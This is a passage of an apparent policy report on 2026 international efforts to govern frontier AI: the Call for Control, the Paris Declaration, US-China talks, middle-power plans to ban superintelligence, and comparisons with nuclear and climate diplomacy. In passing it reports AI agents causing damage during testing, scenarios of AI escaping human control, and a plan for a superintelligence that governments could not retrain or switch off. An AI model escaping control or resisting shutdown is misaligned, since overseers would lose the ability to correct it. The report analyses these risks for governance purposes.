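Whichever figure is right, the Call started with about a tenth of the UN's members. By comparison, 127 states eventually backed Austria's pledge on nuclear weapons. No Latin American or Pacific island state signed the Call at launch, although Latin America had led the way on nuclear-weapon-free zones. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either. France's absence made headlines at home, as in Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

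Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, and Australia is another American ally. No NATO member has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so this coalition is very different from the one behind that treaty. The 20 countries have more money and expertise and easier access to Washington, but they also have more to lose if Washington objects. That may be one reason the Call names no country and asks for no binding commitments.

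### An institution and its thresholds

The proposed institution would "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders did not say who would run it, what the thresholds would be or what states would do once they had met. It is also unclear which states it would convene. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB in which the institution summons the states that cross the limits. The English text suggests a general meeting about a new danger, which the United States or China would accept much more easily than a body that called them to account.

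A threshold can be based on how much computation went into a model or on what the model can do. The first is easier to measure. Engineers estimate the computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company can calculate this before training starts, so a government could have early warning. But training methods keep improving. If companies could reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year, next year's version of that model would need only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous.

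The Call refers to capability thresholds, which avoid this problem. Governments might agree, for example, to meet when an AI agent can break into a well-defended company network without human help. But someone has to test for that ability after the model exists, and everyone has to trust the test.

Some governments have begun to work on common tests. In November 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed a network with the EU's AI Office. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. An international threshold would mean little if countries'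 tests disagreed on whether a model had crossed it.

The three institutes could choose Llama because anyone can download it. For most of the strongest models they need the company's cooperation, and the network has no power to demand it. To verify compliance, an institution would need either national laws that oblige companies to admit inspectors or a treaty under which governments promise to pass such laws.

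Tests before release would also miss some of the danger. The Hugging Face hack and the British incident both happened during testing, so the agents did damage, or could have, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. Rules for frontier AI therefore have to cover what companies and government testers do with models in their own laboratories. The Paris Declaration addresses this, but the Call does not.

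### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the original six states of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, which are Anthropic,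 Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

The developers' clearest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have independent oversight of their safety work. They promised less on outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. This wording lets a company carry on much as before.

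The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report serious risks without retaliation. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Governments and companies agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository, but they set no deadlines.

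| Subject | The Call, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory tests before release; evaluators get sufficient access | Developers support it where they find it appropriate |
| Training and internal use | Not covered | Shutdown mechanisms |
| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies share information and explore whether they need a "cooperation mechanism" |
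| Liability | Not covered | Governments recognise a need for clearer laws |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | None |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | None |

The declaration contains one strong sentence, which commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this commitment matters depends on the national authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US government did not sign. French, Japanese or British authorities can regulate what these companies sell or do in their countries, but most of the training and internal testing happens elsewhere.

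Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI) and the leading Chinese developers did not sign the declaration either. So only two of the three companies with the strongest public models accepted it. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the text is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Governments had set out to find such limits in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

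The follow-up has been modest so far. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed that their AI institutes would share methods for testing models and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

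### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call's launch, that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A week later he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies at the White House. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026) describes the accord's force as moral.

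The American accord nevertheless has a timetable, which the Paris Declaration lacks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Google, Meta and SpaceX have thus accepted commitments from their own government but declined commitments sought by other governments, perhaps because Washington can do more to help or hurt them. The US government can drop the accord at any time, and other countries have no say in what the auditors look for.

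The United States has been more willing to talk to China than to join a larger group. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

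In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China therefore does not object to international bodies for AI as such, but it would presumably prefer one it had helped to design. That gives supporters of the Norwegian and Finnish idea something to negotiate about with Beijing, while they have no similar opening in Washington.

A direct channel between the two powers could matter more in an emergency than anything agreed in Paris, because they could act on a warning at once. But every other country would depend on what the two chose to disclose. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital network in Kenya, Washington and Beijing could discuss it without telling the Kenyans. The shared incident reports requested in the Call would be useful to Kenya even if they did nothing to slow the two powers down.

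### Did the calls lead or follow?

Supporters can point to events after September. The Paris signatories cited the Call as part of the groundwork for their declaration. Britain, France and Japan had stayed out of the Call but joined Norway and Finland seven weeks later. The companies also signed a text in which governments describe loss of control over AI as a risk to be managed, and campaigners can now quote it back to them.

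But most of this was already under way before the Call. The Hugging Face hack had alarmed governments during the summer. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that the heads of several leading AI companies had been saying for weeks that development should slow down. On the day of the launch, the UN's new scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the Call, but he announced that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. The idea of thresholds also predated the Call. Governments had discussed it in Seoul, and in September 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ireland's former president Mary Robinson were among those who called for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*.

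The Paris Declaration left out the Call's three requests, for mandatory testing, capability thresholds and an international institution, all of which went further than the companies had. It did include international cooperation, common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had told the UN Security Council they favoured on 23 September, two days after the launch. This suggests that the Call helped governments organise around demands the companies already accepted, but has not yet moved the companies or the great powers towards the harder ones. Ten weeks is a short time to judge by, though, given that the small island states waited seven years for their 1.5 °C goal.

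An interviewer asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call for international control changes. He conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice except diplomacy when a few companies in a few countries do the leading research.

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He argues that countries have another choice. He welcomed the leaders' appeals but wants every country to license AI developers, hold companies and their executives liable for harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Countries would bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets.

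The threat of exclusion would give the EU leverage because its market is too large for most companies to give up, but it would work much less well for Norway or Kenya alone. A company could also keep its most dangerous model for internal use and sell a weaker one abroad, so losing a foreign market might not stop it from building the model. And a country that shut out the leading companies would lose tools that its businesses, hospitals and cyber defences may need. These drawbacks probably explain why the leaders asked for cooperation first, but an appeal with no penalty for refusing gives the companies little reason to accept more than they already wanted.

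### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the forum. The G20 is attractive because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. It has 21 members, including the European and African Unions. Nine have signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, counting the European Commission's signature for the EU. The other twelve include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, as well as Russia, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

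Burnham could aim for a statement that all of them would accept. Britain managed something similar in November 2023, when the United States and China both signed the declaration of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. A promise to keep AI under human control might now be achievable, because Trump and Xi have both used similar language. Extending their incident channel to other governments would be more useful, since it would give those governments information they lack. Bessent's role may help, because he attended the Paris meeting and, as treasury secretary, already represents the United States among the G20's finance ministers. Trump's objection from September would apply to anything that looked like international regulation.

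A second possibility is to use the presidency to gather a smaller group that could add deadlines and common risk thresholds to the Paris Declaration. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's models, has its headquarters in London, so the British government is better placed than most to press Google to join. The risk, as with the landmine ban, is that the states and companies that matter most stay away. This risk is greater for AI because one unsafe laboratory outside the group could harm everyone in it.

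Britain could also concentrate on the tests. Its AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, and the existing network includes the United States. Governments can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability without saying what they would do about it, so Washington might take part even while it rejects international governance. Sweden's seismologists prepared for the test ban in much the same way, but they had twenty years, and frontier models are changing much faster than nuclear weapons did. Britain would do best to pursue the tests and the smaller agreement together, and to seek a G20 statement on incident reporting without delaying either.

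## Proposals for middle states to prevent superintelligence

The 2026 calls for control of AI set no penalty for refusing. Some campaigners and researchers want middle states to go much further and stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Under their plan, middle states would ban it among themselves by treaty, then use trade to press the United States and China to join. Critics reply that Washington would never give in, and that middle states should first secure access to American AI. No government has adopted the plan. It relies on states that control important parts of the AI supply chain, but they may control them for only a few more years.

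### Why middle states might lose whoever wins

The plan comes from people linked to Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a campaign group. Their paper *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) supports the plan by arguing that once AI systems can do AI research, whoever has the best system will improve fastest and pull further ahead until it has military superiority over everyone else. Neither superpower could safely let the other get there first, so both would race.

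According to the paper, such a race would end in one of three ways: one superpower permanently dominates the world, powerful AI escapes human control, possibly causing human extinction, or the side that is falling behind attacks while it still can. Middle powers could not afford to compete, and none could stop the race alone. A few have nuclear weapons, but the paper argues that nuclear threats over another country's AI research would probably not work, because nobody could define clearly what would trigger them.

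A middle power could instead side with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". That superpower would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and afterwards respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it. If, for illustration, each of these four outcomes had a 70 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the wager would succeed about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴).

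The argument depends heavily on its first step. A shortage of chips or slow experiments might still hold back automated research, in which case rivals could keep up. The paper gives no detailed forecast for that case, but argues that middle powers would still lose influence as foreign companies automated their economies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) leaves the question open and describes four possible futures, depending on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. Middle powers are in most danger if progress is fast and the gap is large.

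The United States has already shown that it can cut other countries off from AI models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos access to fifteen partner countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June but kept the power to restore them. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence.

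### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Members of the proposed treaty would promise not to develop superintelligence and would accept checks on their own AI research. They would stop selling AI-related hardware and software to non-members and buying AI services from them. The proposal cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for restricting trade with non-members.

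If an outsider continued with dangerous research, all members would together impose penalties agreed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to sanctions and finally to economic isolation. Under the proposal, members would also have a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Acting together would make their response predictable and spread the harm from any retaliation among them.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, no member would be bound by measures too weak to work. The output condition is fairly easy to meet, since the European Union and Britain together produce about a fifth of the world total. The population condition is much harder. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 760 million people, less than half of the 1.6 billion required.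 They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria. The 20 countries that signed the Call for Control in September have about 6 per cent of the world's people.

As the coalition grew, staying outside it would become more expensive. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see that it could isolate its rival by joining, and that both would then join. The proposal acknowledges that this depends on timing. A government that expects to have superintelligence within a few years might accept almost any economic loss to get it.

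ControlAI has found some support in parliaments. According to ControlAI (2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, and more than 110 lawmakers in Britain recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, no longer looks only to middle powers. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. In Canada, experts met in June to discuss a middle-power coalition for AI safety. One policy adviser complained that Mark Carney's Davos speech had led to little, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

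### Leicht's critique

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to influence AI development from outside, but thinks those requirements make it hopeless. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, because AI is too strategically important and standing up to foreign regulators wins votes too easily. He expects a Democratic administration to resist as well.

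He also thinks the coalition would fall apart. Its members have different politics and interests, and the United States could reward any that left. Most are short of money and worried about their own standing, so few would use their bargaining power to benefit the whole world. He adds that such proposals make AI safety look like a foreign attempt to control American companies, which makes it harder to promote in Washington. He suggests that safety advocates instead help middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI and strengthen their economies.

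In an online discussion, one of the plan's authors answered a similar objection about defection. He conceded that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. But his main argument was that a government would be hard to buy off if it expected superintelligence to destroy its country or, at best, leave it at America's mercy.

That reply makes sense as a cost-benefit calculation. A government should stay in the coalition if

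p × V > C

where p is how much its membership raises the chance of success, V is what success is worth to it, and C is the cost of American retaliation. If p is 1 per cent and retaliation would cost 5 per cent of a year's national output, success has to be worth more than five years' output. A government that fears extinction would easily value it that highly, but one that considers superintelligence far-fetched would not.

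Past American pressure suggests that the coalition would struggle to recruit the countries with a strong position in the chip industry, whose membership would most raise its chance of success. Most of them are American allies or, like Taiwan, depend on American protection, so they would also have the most to lose by joining. The American campaign against the treaty banning nuclear weapons worked on nearly all NATO allies, but not on countries like Honduras.

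*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons from nuclear history. One concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers saw that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was in their mutual interest, and that the same is likely to be true of AI. If so, pressure from middle states would help mainly by hastening an agreement that the United States and China had begun to want.

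### Access, pooled resources or a deal between the superpowers

Leicht wants middle powers to make themselves useful to American AI companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he proposed that they host data centres in return for the same commercial access to new models that American customers get. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, because the companies would then have a reason to lobby against export restrictions. He said a technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks.

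In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) objects that tying European industry to American AI laboratories would only deepen Europe's dependence. Her objection has some force, since a country that reorganises its hospitals and factories around one company's model is easier to threaten. But refusing the best models could leave the country poorer and weaker.

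The research organisation Forethought has published a plan that assumes superintelligence will arrive. In the first stage, middle powers keep as much leverage as they can by building data centres, investing in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. They also prepare to turn to China if the United States denies them access. In the second stage, they demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help one country crush another. The United States could still grow far richer than its allies but could not use the system to conquer them.

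The second stage would be very difficult to make binding, because the US government would have to be unable to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with a more obedient one. The plan acknowledges that this would permanently hand political and military power to an AI. People who fear losing control of AI are unlikely to consider this a safeguard. The plan suggests demanding a pause first, but only as a stopgap.

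Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) instead argues for pooling resources. No middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but a group of them could combine their capacity, concentrate on AI for industry and buy from one another. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* finds that such states could together train competitive frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $670 billion that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay. A successful project would also add another competitor to the race that Conjecture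 and ControlAI want to stop.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would limit the scale of AI training and verify that members comply, while leaving current AI applications available. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles, including rules for settling disputes and for orderly withdrawal, and sanctions against outsiders, with force as a last resort.

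If the two superpowers agreed to it, this proposal would work far better than anything middle states could do alone, but it needs both of them from the start. The middle-power treaty proposal aims to pressure them to agree, and it suggests using MIRI's verification rules.

### Who holds the levers

All these plans except MIRI's need middle powers to have something the superpowers want. Governments often have less control over such assets than it seems. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while activity on Vietnamese territory accounts for four. They caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

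The Netherlands probably has the strongest single lever. CIRSD, a Serbian policy centre, points out that the Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in the world. These machines print the tiny patterns on advanced chips. However, American export rules also cover foreign-made chip equipment, and ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, so the United States could retaliate against the company directly.

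Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and South Korea leads in the fast memory they need. An American company, Micron, also makes this memory, so a South Korean embargo could slow production but not stop it. A Taiwanese embargo would do far more damage. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and TSMC's biggest customers are American, so Taiwan would be risking both its security and its main industry.

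Replacing these suppliers would be slow but possible. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* estimates that the superpowers could build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes a precedent from 2019, when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea and South Korea responded by developing its own supply. Indonesia also found in its dispute over virus samples that others can find substitutes for what a country withholds, though chip factories are much harder to replace than a virus sample.

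Chips already in data centres would also keep working during an embargo. Suppose that each year the stock of chips normally triples and better methods triple what developers can do with each chip, so effective computing power grows ninefold. An embargo that stopped all new chips would cut this growth to threefold, and two years under embargo would bring as much progress as one year without it. The delay could give states more time to negotiate, but it would not end the race to build superintelligence.

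Europe can use access to its market as leverage without Taiwan or South Korea. Since shutting out American AI services would also hurt European businesses, rules on what companies may sell are a more realistic option. Their effect depends on whether a company has to change the model itself. If it can sell the same model everywhere and only write extra safety reports for Europe, the rules will hardly affect how it develops AI. Leicht expects the US government to intervene whenever a European rule becomes a real burden.

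Data centres give middle powers some bargaining power, but not much. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. American companies will build abroad if they can do it quickly, and Leicht thinks they would be interested in a large site that is ready within one to two years. Chatham House points to the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data-centre programme, as a country that aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength. Leicht counters that the Emirates were in no position to ask for much beyond the chips. Hosting data centres may secure a country access to AI, but it also gives companies more computing power, which works against a plan to halt AI development.

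Talent is the weakest of the levers. The Oxford Martin School reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But governments cannot withhold people as they can machines, so they would have to attract researchers home with money, computing power and interesting work. If AI systems take over much of AI research, as the plan to ban superintelligence assumes, human researchers will also give these governments less bargaining power.

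The levers would be stronger in combination. *The Future's Not Set* recounts a coalition sketched by the German investor Judith Dada, which would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory chips, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. It would use them to negotiate for access to American models, not to stop their development. Washington might still win over the coalition's members one at a time.

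Retaliation would harm each of these countries differently. The June order shows that the United States can cut off access to AI models overnight, and it also provides many allies with military protection. Leicht grants that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but calls using it to halt AI development "economically suicidal". They might still use it if they feared superintelligence more than economic ruin, or if they could credibly threaten an embargo without having to carry it out. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such leverage is worth having in almost any future because it gives a country some protection against being cut off.

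### What middle powers have enacted

A country that wants others to stop building superintelligence could begin with its own laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed written provisions in 19 countries and territories and the EU, as of 30 July 2026, on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

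| Jurisdiction | Position on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Binding rules on all four subjects |
| South Korea | Binding duties on AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks |
| Australia | Binding risk assessment for suppliers of some internet services, not for model developers |
| Brazil | Binding risk rules for courts and for synthetic election material |
| Japan | All four subjects covered, none by binding law |
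| Kenya | All four subjects covered, none by binding law; strict duties in a bill |
| Chile, Nigeria | Proposals only |
| South Africa | Nothing; the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 |

Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models tested. Governments also prohibit particular uses of AI nearly four times as often as they prohibit dangerous abilities. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit an ability, so most of these governments would have almost no existing rules to build on.

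The survey leaves out defence and national security, and does not measure whether anyone enforces the rules. Its categories draw partly on EU law, which helps the EU rank highest, but this can hardly explain the lack of binding law elsewhere. Kenya and South Africa both signed the Call for Control less than two months after the survey closed, asking AI companies for tests that neither country required by law.

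Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps before they agree internationally on which abilities to prohibit. Most would give up little by doing so, because they have no frontier developer to restrain. For the same reason, a national ban on superintelligence in most of these countries would have little direct effect beyond keeping developers from moving there. It would still show that a government was willing to accept the rule it wanted to impose on the United States and China.

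## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the ten cases on the same points. No state creates pandemic risk the way a state builds a bomb, so the pandemic row covers those who hold the vaccines.

| Case and leaders | Lever | Decision rule | Result | Did the states that create the risk join? | Did their conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: Ireland, then eight non-aligned states | Superpowers needed wide membership | Superpower drafts, then an Assembly vote | Treaty, 1968 | Five of the nine nuclear-armed states | Little; arsenals grew until the mid-1980s |
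| Latin American zone: Mexico | Willing states started alone | Each state chose when the treaty bound it | Treaty, 1967 | Five nuclear powers joined a protocol; Argentina and Brazil accepted the treaty in 1994 | Argentina and Brazil renounced the bomb, mainly for other reasons |
| Test ban: Sweden and Norway, then Australia | Seismology | Consensus, then an Assembly vote | Treaty, 1996, not in force | Britain and France did; the United States and China only signed; Russia withdrew its ratification | Nearly all explosive tests stopped |
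| Nuclear ban: Austria, Mexico and four others | Assembly majority | Voting | Treaty, 2017 | None | No clear change |
| 1.5 °C goal: small island states | Moral claim, alliance with the EU | Consensus | Goal, 2015; damage fund, 2022 | Nearly all; the United States left twice | New targets, but record emissions in 2024 |
| World Court: Marshall Islands, Vanuatu | Law | Majority of judges | Nuclear cases dismissed, 2016; climate opinion, 2025 | An opinion needs no members | A few national rulings |
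| Pandemics: Indonesia, then African and other developing states | Virus samples, later consent to a treaty | Mostly consensus | Flu framework, 2011; Pandemic Agreement, 2025, unfinished | Companies signed flu contracts; the United States left the later talks | Vaccine promises, untested |
| Autonomous weapons: Austria, Brazil and others | Large majority | Consensus | Two more years of drafting | They accepted only that mandate | No |
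| Frontier AI: Norway, Finland, France | Public appeals | Voluntary signature | Two non-binding texts, 2026 | Some companies did; the United States and China did not | Too early to tell |
| Superintelligence ban: campaigners, no government | Chips and trade | None yet | Nothing | No | No |

The strictest treaties have the fewest powerful members, with the 2017 nuclear ban at one extreme and the Paris Agreement at the other. The test ban comes closest to combining a strict rule with changed behaviour, though the end of the Cold War also contributed to that change.

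### The same coalition under two rules

The best evidence that decision rules matter comes from cases that were alike in most other ways. In 1996 the nuclear test ban treaty failed in a body that required consensus, but the same text passed easily in one that decided by vote.

The campaigns against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons also resemble each other. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico belonged to both core groups, the Red Cross argued for new law in both, and both had an international network of campaigners. The autonomous weapons campaign won more votes in the General Assembly, but it stayed in a forum that decides by consensus and did not get a treaty. The nuclear campaign moved to a conference that could vote and got one.

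The comparison is imperfect because some governments that supported talks on autonomous weapons make such weapons or expect to buy them, so they had a reason to stay with the great powers. There is also a case for consensus. According to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, vetoes have kept dissatisfied states inside organisations and encouraged members to deliberate. Russia and the United States did stay in the autonomous weapons talks, as this argument predicts, but thirteen years of deliberation did not persuade them to accept binding rules.

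### How the coalitions were built

The International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024) recommends that small states build expertise, chair meetings, form coalitions and mediate. Nearly all the coalitions in the table used at least two of these techniques, so the techniques alone cannot explain why some did better than others.

Most core groups were small, ranging from the five presidents who launched the Latin American zone to the 18 governments behind Vanuatu's question to the World Court. The Latin Americans could make their treaty within one region, while groups that needed a majority in the General Assembly recruited members on several continents. More than half of the countries behind the Call for Control of frontier AI were European, which would make it harder for them to win a UN majority if they ever needed one.

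More coalitions can also make things harder for small states. Betzold and Castro (2017) point to the many overlapping groups in the climate talks, and small delegations lack the people to coordinate with them. A delegation of two that belongs to the Alliance of Small Island States, the Climate Vulnerable Forum and the Group of 77 could spend much of a conference in those groups' internal meetings.

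Small and middle states chaired both successful and failed talks. *The ‘power of process’* compares the climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010. Power and interests stayed largely the same, and the paper attributes much of the difference in results to how the hosts and the UN managed the negotiations. Denmark and Mexico were both sympathetic hosts, so a sympathetic chair was not enough. A chair's draft is also more useful when a vote can settle the remaining disputes. Costa Rica's ambassador could call a vote in the nuclear ban talks, but Vietnam's and Switzerland's ambassadors could not at the conferences they chaired in 2026, which required consensus.

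Coalitions used different outside help depending on whom they had to persuade. Those that needed votes relied mainly on campaigners. Where the great powers had to agree, as on the test ban and the 1.5 °C goal, scientists mattered more. Research on many organisations has not settled whether outsiders generally improve decisions or obstruct them. Vikberg, of Stockholm University, notes that existing studies give some support to both views.

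Money affects who can attend. Britain and France have budgets for UN diplomacy thousands of times larger than Kiribati's, according to the University of Freiburg's magazine, uni'wissen (2013). *Which countries send more delegates to climate change conferences* found that, from 1995 to 2015, a country's resources and its interest in cutting fossil fuel emissions helped explain the size of its delegation. It found little evidence that vulnerable countries sent more people, and countries far from the conference city sent fewer. Norway's paid trip for test-ban delegates and Germany's support for the islands' scientists helped make up for some of the lack of money, but such help depends on a rich country sharing the cause. Klock and Castro (2022) study what poorer countries can do by themselves, such as adding people from outside government or sending more experienced negotiators.

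Coalitions also had to cope with members that changed their minds, and the most durable ones could manage without any particular state. Mexico took over the nuclear ban campaign when Norway stepped back, and the Latin American treaty took effect without Brazil. The plan to ban superintelligence is different because it depends on a few particular countries, and none of the other nine cases offers a precedent for penalising members that leave.

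Betzold and colleagues explain that a longer agenda may make unity harder for a coalition, because it exposes more disagreements, or easier, because members can trade support on one issue for support on another. Island states could trade this way over forests, shipping and adaptation money. A campaign for a single treaty has less to offer a wavering member. Ritchie and Egeland argue that the nuclear ban's supporters therefore also had to use power within their own movement, steering groups with different aims towards one treaty.

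### Does taking part bring influence?

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of money, skill and rules, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of negotiations. Much of this work measures participation, on the assumption that a state that never speaks is unlikely to change the text.

Diana Panke, a political scientist at Freiburg, studied the UN General Assembly and called the tension between formal equality and real inequality there "immense". Large states speak and negotiate more because they have more diplomats, and experts at home to prepare them. But she also found an advantage in being small. As uni'wissen reports, large countries' ministries tell their diplomats exactly which compromises they may accept, while small countries' ministries often have no position on a given resolution, so their diplomats can decide for themselves, and faster. Panke advises small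 states to concentrate on a few subjects and find allies for them.

A later analysis of speaking in 520 international negotiations found that powerful states and those with wide interests spoke most, and that states were more active in small organisations than in large ones. The quietest were small states that had no regional group behind them and whose governments could not produce a position in time. This partly contradicts the idea that a lack of instructions leaves a diplomat free to act, since many diplomats without instructions apparently say nothing. A similar analysis of 100 security negotiations found that smaller and poorer states tended to shelter behind larger partners. One diplomat interviewed for it, from a mission of seven, said that his country's priority was climate change and that he did not care about Sudan.

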